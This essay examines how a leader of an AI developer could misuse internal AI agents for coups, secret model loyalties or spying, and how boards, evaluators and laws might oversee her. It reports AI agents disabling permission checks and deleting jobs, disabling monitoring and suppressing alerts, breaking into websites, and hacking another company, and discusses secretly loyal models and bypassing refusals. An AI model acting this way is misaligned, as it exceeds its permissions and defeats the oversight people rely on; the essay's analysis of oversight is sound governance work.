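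A leader also depends on other companies. Chip makers, power companies, data-centre operators and banks can refuse to deal with her, and she can't dismiss their staff. Forethought considers this a real protection and recommends keeping different parts of the AI supply chain in separate companies. But a data-centre operator may see only that a customer is using a lot of electricity. Suppliers can stop an open seizure of power more easily than a secret loyalty, which might require only their usual services.

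Davidson also argues, in the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a minority can carry out a coup if everyone else believes it has already succeeded. Having many people who would object may therefore not prevent one. He thinks it might be enough for 10 percent of a country's military AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90 percent did nothing during a crisis. The same could happen in a company if most employees disapproved of the chief executive's project but each assumed the board had agreed to it.

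A developer could train its models to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties or get around security, as Forethought recommends. Forethought also suggests that AI in private companies shouldn't help executives undermine oversight by boards or shareholders, which would cover the analysis of directors' votes. Such rules are hard to apply because safety researchers sometimes train a model with a hidden loyalty to practise finding it, and the model asked to help often has too little context to tell their request from a malicious one. Refusals also offer no protection if the chief executive can choose a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

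Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It replies that some, such as government oversight, are beyond any one person's power to remove, and that others will be harder to abandon if they impose little burden and people understand why they exist. It also argues that leaders may never contemplate seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. This last argument is persuasive for someone like Fastow, whose opportunities grew with each permission he received. Limiting opportunities would do less to restrain a leader who already wanted power and was patient enough to weaken the safeguards one at a time.

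The paper adds that even powerful people have reason to support strong protections if they don't know who will end up in control. A chief executive may accept limits on her own use of AI because she fears what a rival would do without them. She has less reason to accept them if her company is far ahead, so the best time to agree on limits is before anyone has a large lead.

On balance, the argument gives good reason to build controls early, but it doesn't give good reason to believe that any current chief executive could stage a coup with 300 agents.

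### Spying on staff, rivals and critics

Lesser misuse doesn't require superhuman AI, and an auditor is much more likely to come across it. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees who each write 50 internal messages a day, and its chief executive wants to know who is talking to the press. At one message every ten seconds, a person would need about 278 hours to read a single day's messages, so the executive would have to assign about 35 people full time. At the same pace, 300 AI agents would finish in under an hour. An employer may have a legal right to search such messages, as Hewlett-Packard did on its own network, but the labor of reading everything and the discomfort of the people asked to do it would no longer protect employees.

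The developer's rivals and critics may also be its customers. A competitor's engineer might paste unreleased code into its public model, and a journalist might use the model to organise notes for an article about the company. A chief executive with access to these records could have agents summarise selected customers' conversations every morning. The limit on access to customer data fails here for the same reason as at Uber, where a written policy did not stop a manager from looking up a reporter's rides.

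A leader could also benefit from a change to a model's instructions. Stix and colleagues mention a report that the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation". An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed the report. The case shows that a single sentence can bias a model's answers in favour of the person who runs the company, but it is not evidence of override by Musk, because Stix and colleagues don't say who ordered the instruction. Fewer people could notice such a bias in a model that only employees use.

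An executive who committed any of these abuses might believe she was protecting the company from a leaker or preparing for an unfair article, much as Patricia Dunn thought she was protecting Hewlett-Packard's board. But Dunn's inquiry needed human investigators, and one of them, Vincent Nye, wrote to his manager that its methods were probably illegal. An AI agent doing Nye's work might have raised the same objection, but perhaps only to the person who had given it the task.

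## What AI developers say about monitoring their own leaders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, recommends that every AI developer's controls on insiders eventually cover its chief executive. Anthropic declines to promise that it will follow this recommendation alone. The company does not say, in the policy or in its public roadmap of safety goals, that anyone reviews its own chief executive's use of its models.

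Developers' statements about monitoring their own leaders can vary widely in strength. If a developer commits to logging every session, including the chief executive's, a critic may later be able to show that it broke its word. If it only sets a goal of doing so by next January, it leaves itself room for delay, and if it recommends that developers in general do so, it binds nobody. A developer that says nothing may still have a good practice. Anthropic (2026) withholds parts of its roadmap from the public, partly so that attackers learn less about its protections, but gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

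What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have promised about their own leaders is a separate question, and Anthropic's documents can't answer it.

### The clause about the chief executive

A table in the policy lists thresholds, which are levels of AI capability that call for stronger protection. For each threshold, it summarises what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. The table mentions the chief executive in the recommendations for every developer, at the threshold for automated research and development.

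Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help malicious insiders cause a catastrophe, even those with the highest level of access. The argument must account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and for the possibility that someone modifies a model without permission. Anthropic expects this to require a usage policy for the developer's own staff, along with compartmentalisation, controls "and/or" monitoring to restrict people's ability to get round that policy, "up to and including the company's CEO".

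The clause addresses the risk that an executive may be able to evade rules that work for everyone else. But because it says "and/or", a developer could follow the recommendation without reading anybody's sessions, for example by preventing any one person from opening a helpful-only model alone. The standard also concerns catastrophic harm, so if a chief executive had agents summarise a critical journalist's conversations, the clause would matter only if the developer's internal usage policy prohibited that kind of spying.

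Anthropic says it can't commit to the third column unilaterally because the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused to install protections while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do its safety research. This is a serious argument about pausing development or spending heavily on security against foreign states, but it is much weaker for reviewing the chief executive's sessions, since a developer that hired a few people to read them would hardly fall behind its competitors. The full recommendation would be more burdensome because it would also restrict engineers who need wide access to do their jobs. Anthropic could still commit to reviewing the chief executive's sessions now and leave the rest for later.

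The threshold may also come too late. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two did before. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain in a normal year, so doubling the rate would produce a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9).

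In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI tools do not meet the second test if they only keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. That makes sense for a test of acceleration. But agents could replace many of the people who might witness a chief executive's conduct while overall progress stayed steady, so a developer might lose most of these witnesses before it met either test.

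The chief executive also helps decide whether the company has reached the threshold. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that discuss whether its models have crossed one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and share it with the board and the trust. The report needs approval from both bodies only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

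Two conditional commitments could give the clause some force. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model beyond the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained the risk, "along the lines of" its industry recommendations, and will delay development if necessary for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. The first is more relevant to override, because the leader of a company far ahead of its rivals has the most to gain from exclusive access. However, because the argument need only be "along the lines of" the recommendations, Anthropic could argue that it has contained the risk without restricting its chief executive.

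The wording may well change, because Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Version 3.4, which contains the clause, took effect on 8 July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must approve them, so a chief executive could not delete the clause alone.

Anthropic has at least become more demanding about insiders. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. It reasoned that relatively few employees could steal a model and that they did not significantly affect the risk. The 2026 recommendation, which applies only once models are much more capable, is based on the assumption that the most privileged insider may be malicious.

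### "Eyes on everything" by January 2027

Anthropic plans to keep something closer to a usage log. In its roadmap, it set a goal of moving toward an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027, and the goal was still open on 19 October 2026. The company wants comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities, which AI would search for security threats and for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)".

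A chief executive is a human insider on any ordinary reading, so the goal could cover her, depending on what counts as a critical development activity. The records should include a session in which she told an agent to change the training data for the next model. They might not include one in which she had 300 agents go through employees' messages to find out who had talked to a reporter, because that is not AI development, so the goal is weakest against spying. Anthropic also does not say who would receive an alert about a senior person.

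Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress on them openly. The record so far is mixed, according to the roadmap and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026):

| Goal | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find more ways round its own safeguards than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March, after which Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal |
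| Complete the first phase of a prototype high-security research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved, but with little work on physical security |
| Check systematically that training follows the company's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Move toward "eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Still open |

To its credit, Anthropic itself disclosed the delays and changes of plan. The retired goal included checking a sample of training data against Anthropic's constitution, the public document that describes how its Claude models should behave. This check could have caught some tampering, but Anthropic stopped doing it routinely because it found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

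Testing less after earlier tests find nothing is a reasonable way to save effort if the threat is honest error. But auditors test for management override every year, regardless of earlier results. A review of executives' sessions would probably find nothing for years, and a developer could cite that as a reason to end the reviews.

### What signed tokens prove

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it was signing all its internal token traffic. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and signing them attaches a cryptographic mark that lets someone check where they came from.

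The work began as a project called "provable inference". Anthropic wanted to attribute outputs to a specific set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. It worried that sophisticated attackers might alter a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. The company has since built a prototype that checks which weights produced the outputs of models in production. Signing has so far caught one integrity glitch, which Anthropic calls extremely rare and benign.

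Verification of this kind could help against one form of override, in which a chief executive has an engineer replace an approved model with a copy altered to favour her. The copy's outputs should fail the check, as long as neither she nor the engineer controls the signing keys or the list of approved weights. But if she had the original model trained to favour her, the approved weights would already contain that loyalty, and every output would pass.

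The check would also pass if she used an unaltered model to find out which directors might vote against her, because the model would be working as its engineers intended. Signing therefore isn't a review of users, but it may make one more reliable, since a reviewer needs to know that the recorded outputs are the ones the model produced.

### Gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring

Anthropic already monitors much of its employees' AI use. Its February 2026 Risk Report has sections on automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and on monitoring proposed code changes. In offline monitoring, software examines a session afterwards and does not intervene while it is running. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had expanded this monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents.

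An earlier incident shows what can happen in the gaps that "most" leaves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, relays the company's description of an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored offline. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs.

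Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. When the commentary appeared in mid-August, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

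Nothing suggests that this employee was an executive or meant any harm. But the incident shows that someone at Anthropic could use agents on sensitive systems without leaving the usual record. The company noticed only because something broke, and nothing would break if a chief executive had agents read files.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a second lapse, in which the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A single flag intended only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

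If staff used the flag as intended, some of their sessions presumably ran without that logging too, though other systems may have recorded them. The flag would also be very convenient for an executive who wanted to misuse a model. A developer would do better to control safeguards and logging separately, so that anyone who turns off a safeguard for a good reason still leaves a record.

Even complete records are useful only if someone examines them in time. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour by its models. He points out that in one evaluation they had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search its past transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that it generally ran automated reviews after the fact and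 on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. It also found that some human reviewers had wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Uber's failure to read its alerts was similar, and neither company's failure required a dishonest executive.

Much of this monitoring is also aimed at the models. Anthropic's April 2026 update on alignment risk, which assesses the company's monitoring, examines ways an AI might do damage, such as undermining safety research or running a hidden copy of itself. A monitor that looks for agents exceeding their instructions may not flag an agent that follows an improper instruction from the chief executive. The controls Anthropic is building for employees have a similar limit. They are meant to stop staff from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections, but an executive who orders an exemption does so on purpose.

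The gaps matter more because customers have no access to one of Anthropic's best models. According to thezvi, the August Risk Report describes a "Model 2" that Anthropic will use only internally and that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, though the improvement is smaller than the jump between two earlier generations of Claude. Customers therefore have no direct way of learning what an insider could do with it.

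It is also unclear who supervises the people running the controls. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding security plans under which anyone who wanted access to model weights would have to justify the request and get another employee's approval. An Executive Risk Council "sponsored by executive leadership" would oversee the security programmes. These are sensible checks on engineers, but an employee approving a chief executive's request works for the chief executive, as do the council's sponsors. Anthropic may have changed these arrangements since.

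### Reporting the chief executive

An employee may notice something that the monitors miss. Anthropic commits to maintaining a process for staff to report possible breaches of its scaling policy, anonymously if they wish, and to protecting them from retaliation. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent clause for complaints about the chief executive.

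The omission is strange, because the reason for involving the board is even stronger when the suspect is the chief executive. An executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer probably reports to the chief executive, or could be one. A matching clause would also need to exclude the suspect as a recipient, since chief executives often sit on their own boards.

Anthropic commits to updating its board every quarter on all reports, whether substantiated or not, so directors should learn of a complaint about the chief executive within about three months if everyone follows the policy. But whoever writes the update could play the complaint down. Anthropic also commits to notifying the board promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. That requires somebody to investigate the chief executive first and conclude that the complaint is justified.

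The complaint may not even qualify. Suppose the chief executive tells the security team to stop logging her account, and an engineer finds out. The order doesn't obviously breach the policy, because the policy's only limit on chief executives is a recommendation to the industry.

The engineer could make a better case from the Risk Reports. Anthropic commits to keeping its practice in line with the protections it describes in them, or to reporting noteworthy changes. If it had written that monitoring covered all staff, an undisclosed exemption for the chief executive would arguably break that commitment. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports, so one of them might notice the discrepancy. Anthropic could strengthen the channel considerably by stating in its next Risk Report whether its monitoring includes the chief executive.

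Outsiders can see less of the other reporting routes. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic's noncompliance policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. It doesn't cover every violation of the law, or misconduct unrelated to the scaling policy. Anthropic has said it handles these under other policies, which AIWI described as not yet public. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions a whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy for employees, which may include a direct route to the board for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic also expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations. That could help the engineer, who isn't sure whether the exemption is a violation.

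Anthropic says it will commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the quarterly updates reached the board, but would have less reason to ask whether the company handled a particular complaint well. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to internal information than outside evaluators usually have. It does not say in its roadmap whether they will be able to see executives' sessions.

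### If a competitor went first

Other developers could influence how Anthropic monitors its chief executive. Under a third conditional commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it has strong evidence that the protection reduces the risks Anthropic prioritises much better than its own does. The commitment applies only if Anthropic can also introduce the protection at a similar or lower cost. If Google DeepMind let an independent reviewer read its chief executive's sessions and published proof that the reviews took place, Anthropic would have to consider doing the same. It could still argue that the change would not reduce catastrophic risk enough to trigger the commitment.

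According to thezvi, Elon Musk said that xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. This raises the question of who would review Musk's own sessions, though the remark is second-hand and a security or legal team could read his logs. If xAI or any other developer reviews its leader's sessions but keeps the practice secret, Anthropic will have no evidence of it, and Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors will not apply.

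## Boards, outside auditors and laws with power over AI executives

A developer's promise to monitor its chief executive is worth little if she can drop it and nobody outside her authority can object. A board, an outside evaluator or a state might object, but how much each could do depends on whether its remit covers use of models inside the company, whether it can see one person's records, who receives its findings, and whether the chief executive can remove or overrule it. In early December 2026 the answers were roughly these:

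| Body or rule | Covers internal use? | Can see one person's records? | Who receives the findings? | Can the chief executive remove or overrule the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Yes, if directors ask | In principle | Directors | Not formally, but in 2023 staff and investors forced the board to reverse itself |
| Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, if directors ask | The board can in principle; the trust's rights are not public | Directors and perhaps trustees | Not alone, though shareholders can override the trust |
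| Boards of Meta and xAI | Yes, if directors ask | In principle | Directors | Yes, through the founder's votes |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Yes | Only if Anthropic's own risk staff can | The public, after redactions | Anthropic chose the team but cannot block its reports |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Yes, within an agreed scope | Not part of the announced scope | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI agrees the scope and approves access |
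| White House Accord | Not expressly | No such right | A committee of the board | The company picks the auditor |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, but with an undefined threshold | No, only summaries | State officials | No, but the company writes the summaries |
| EU code of practice | Probably, in most cases | No, mainly descriptions of policy | EU officials | No, but the company judges which changes matter |

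### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had strong formal powers. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, so no shareholder could outvote it, and four of the six directors agreed on the dismissal.

Altman returned five days later. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire him and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many believed in Altman, and many also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

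The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, the same month Altman rejoined the board. According to the summary, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. They also found that the old board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who oversaw the investigation had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

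The dispute is only indirect evidence of how a board would handle a chief executive's abuse of AI models, because it was not about Altman's own use of OpenAI's models. It does show that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive can fail within a week if the staff and the main investor side with him. The directors made this more likely by giving employees no example of what Altman had concealed. One of them, Helen Toner, said months later that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board with a log of its chief executive's model use would at least have something specific to show people, if it could disclose the log without revealing company secrets.

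AI agents could strengthen either the board or the chief executive. Altman's staff had leverage because OpenAI could not operate without them. If agents did most of the work, a board could dismiss a popular chief executive without fearing that a staff walkout would stop the company from operating. But employees would also lose their leverage over a chief executive they distrusted, and she might control the agents when the board voted.

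OpenAI has since reorganised, but a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The second of the two who do not, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. The other nine must supervise a company they also help to run, so the Foundation is a weak check on anything the company's board has already accepted.

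### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave the power to appoint directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to hold the company to its mission. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report that directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on the board. A chief executive who wanted to stop an inquiry would therefore have to persuade directors she did not choose. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would elect their own successors, so she would not choose future trustees either.

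The trust's weaknesses are harder to measure because its governing agreement is not public. Yoshino and Lemos note that trustees serve terms of only one year and that shareholders keep "little-understood powers" to override them. A trustee who pressed an unwelcome question might have to win re-election from colleagues within a year. Even a determined trustee would have to act through the directors, who could demand the chief executive's usage log or dismiss her.

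Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's AI trust in July 2026, bringing experience of supervising powerful institutions. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that critics still question the trust's structure. A famous trustee may be harder for a company to ignore, but he can act only on the information he is given.

Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to rule on its content decisions, and they recommend a similar body for AI developers. Its members would have fixed, staggered terms, funding that the company cannot withdraw, and protection from removal except for cause. They would publish reasoned decisions, some of them binding. Yoshino and Lemos can be expected to favor their own institution, and it rules on posts, not on the conduct of Meta's chief executive. But a reviewer of executives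 would need secure funding and tenure, and the trust's one-year terms provide neither.

### Founders who can replace the board

At Meta, the founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each. For example, if outsiders own 100 shares with one vote each and a founder owns 15 with ten votes each, the founder has 13 percent of the shares but 60 percent of the votes (150 of 250). The founder can then choose the directors even if every other shareholder objects.

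Elon Musk's position at xAI is similar. His rocket company SpaceX, which he also controls, acquired xAI in February 2026.

An audit committee at such a company can still read the log, question the founder and write down what it found. Minority shareholders can sue, and directors who ignored clear evidence of wrongdoing could be personally liable. But the committee cannot remove the founder, who can remove its members. The most its members can do against his wishes is resign publicly, as Tom Perkins did at Hewlett-Packard.

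Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is closer to the head of a division because he answers to the chief executive of Alphabet. Alphabet's head office could review his use of models without involving the board. The difficulty of overseeing the top executive would then apply to Alphabet's chief executive.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access".

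CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

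This is the best arrangement any developer has announced, but it is still unclear whether it covers the chief executive. An employee normally cannot read the chief executive's files. If Anthropic's risk staff have no right to open Amodei's sessions, METR has no such right either, because its access is comparable to theirs. The exemption for privileged information could also matter more for executives than for anyone else, because so much of their work involves lawyers.

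METR's team could instead learn of a problem from Anthropic's staff. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages them to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An engineer ordered to stop logging an account could then tell someone who does not work for the chief executive.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from an earlier METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say so, list what was missing in general terms, and state its overall conclusions about risk. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies speed up. He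 also said that this review was separate from the embedded evaluators' work.

The right to describe a redaction is valuable when the redaction concerns an executive. If METR reported that Anthropic had withheld the evidence for a finding about a senior manager's sessions, directors and journalists would know what to ask about. Anthropic would gain little by withholding the evidence, because doing so would be newsworthy.

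### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own controls.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two plan a further test of its monitoring.
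- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics mainly complain that this falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment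 has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rule about unapproved employees would be a serious obstacle to reporting an executive, because an engineer with something to report about the chief executive would know that her employer would hear of the conversation before it properly began. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's conditions, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and he thinks the assessors are credible.

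A recent dispute at OpenAI may make employees more cautious about talking to outside evaluators, even though outsiders cannot tell which side is right. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputes this account.

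These assessors would not look for override even with unlimited access, because their work, like much of Anthropic's own monitoring, focuses on the models. Apollo will test whether a model could covertly work against its developer's intentions, so agents that faithfully spied on employees for the chief executive would pass. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work on models that came to favour the preferences of an automated grader over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. In that research, following the leadership is the desired behaviour, whereas an auditor of executives would have to ask when a model should have refused.

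### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, one-page agreement. The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

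The fourth layer is the most useful against override. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the committee will "oversee and receive reports from" the internal teams and the outside auditors, and will make sure the company fixes what they find. An outside auditor who found a gap in the monitoring of executives could therefore report it to directors without going through the chief executive.

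The auditor assesses controls on "the capabilities and alignment" of models, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples, and the companies promise that their models will not hack other systems. Neither commitment requires the companies to control the people who give the models instructions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor and no agreed method of testing. Each company can decide who counts as independent, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley sets a legal minimum of independence for audit committees. At Meta, the members of the independent committee will depend on Zuckerberg's votes for their seats.

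The signatories accepted that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law. A federal task force announced on 4 October is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. For now, a company that quietly dropped one of the layers would face embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled the public, but no penalty under the Accord.

### California and New York

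California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are unusual in explicitly covering internal use. Kwon and Casper compare their provisions, which are nearly identical. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send state officials a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter.

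Neither law defines when its review of internal use begins. A developer must review its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, and Kwon and Casper point out that "extensively" could refer to the number of hours, the number of systems connected to the model, or how much the company relies on its work. This ambiguity makes management override particularly hard to catch. A developer that gives a new model to 2,000 employees is plainly using it extensively, but if only the chief executive and three trusted engineers have it, the company can argue that it isn't. Forethought warns about this kind of exclusive access.

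The officials receive summaries, not the underlying data, and have no independent means of checking them. In the example of the chief executive's Saturday session with a helpful-only model, the company could accurately report in its next quarterly summary that it had assessed the risks of internal use and found them acceptable, without mentioning the session. Both laws also concentrate on catastrophes, which are far more severe than reading a journalist's conversations. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

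SB 53 does more for whistleblowers. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses. Anthropic's own noncompliance policy makes no similar provision for cases where the suspect is the chief executive. But SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes an engineer on the security team but not the chief executive's assistant, who might know more.

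New York's version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower protection equivalent to California's, according to Kwon and Casper. It requires developers to register with the state and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Officials learn from registration which companies to question, but not which models those companies keep for internal use.

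The state can hold a company to its framework, so much depends on what the company chooses to write in it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the law requires Anthropic to describe its approach to internal use but gives a regulator very little to enforce. The state rules may also not last in their present form, because a draft federal bill from Anthropic, to which Calvin objects, would override significant parts of state law.

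States can also use older and broader laws. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found. The suit is about agents that acted on their own, but the same method would work against an executive. Once a case is under way, the state can ask the court to order the company to produce internal records, including one person's. But a prosecutor needs a reason to sue first, and won't have one if the abuse is well hidden.

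One allegation in the suit bears on usage logs. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If agents can do this by themselves, a chief executive might get them to do it for her, and no engineer would receive an improper order that he could report.

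### Audits by law, and the European code

Several state bills would give outside auditors a formal role. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits, which would give companies a reason to seek certification but also to prefer the least demanding certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. It would make auditors answerable to someone other than their clients, but it would not require them to examine executives.

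Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. These would be a clear advance on the Accord because a company could not decline them, and its chief executive could not cancel them after an unwelcome finding. Their value against override would depend on the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is the developer's own safety framework, and the framework does not mention the chief executive's account, an auditor can find the company fully compliant without examining that account.

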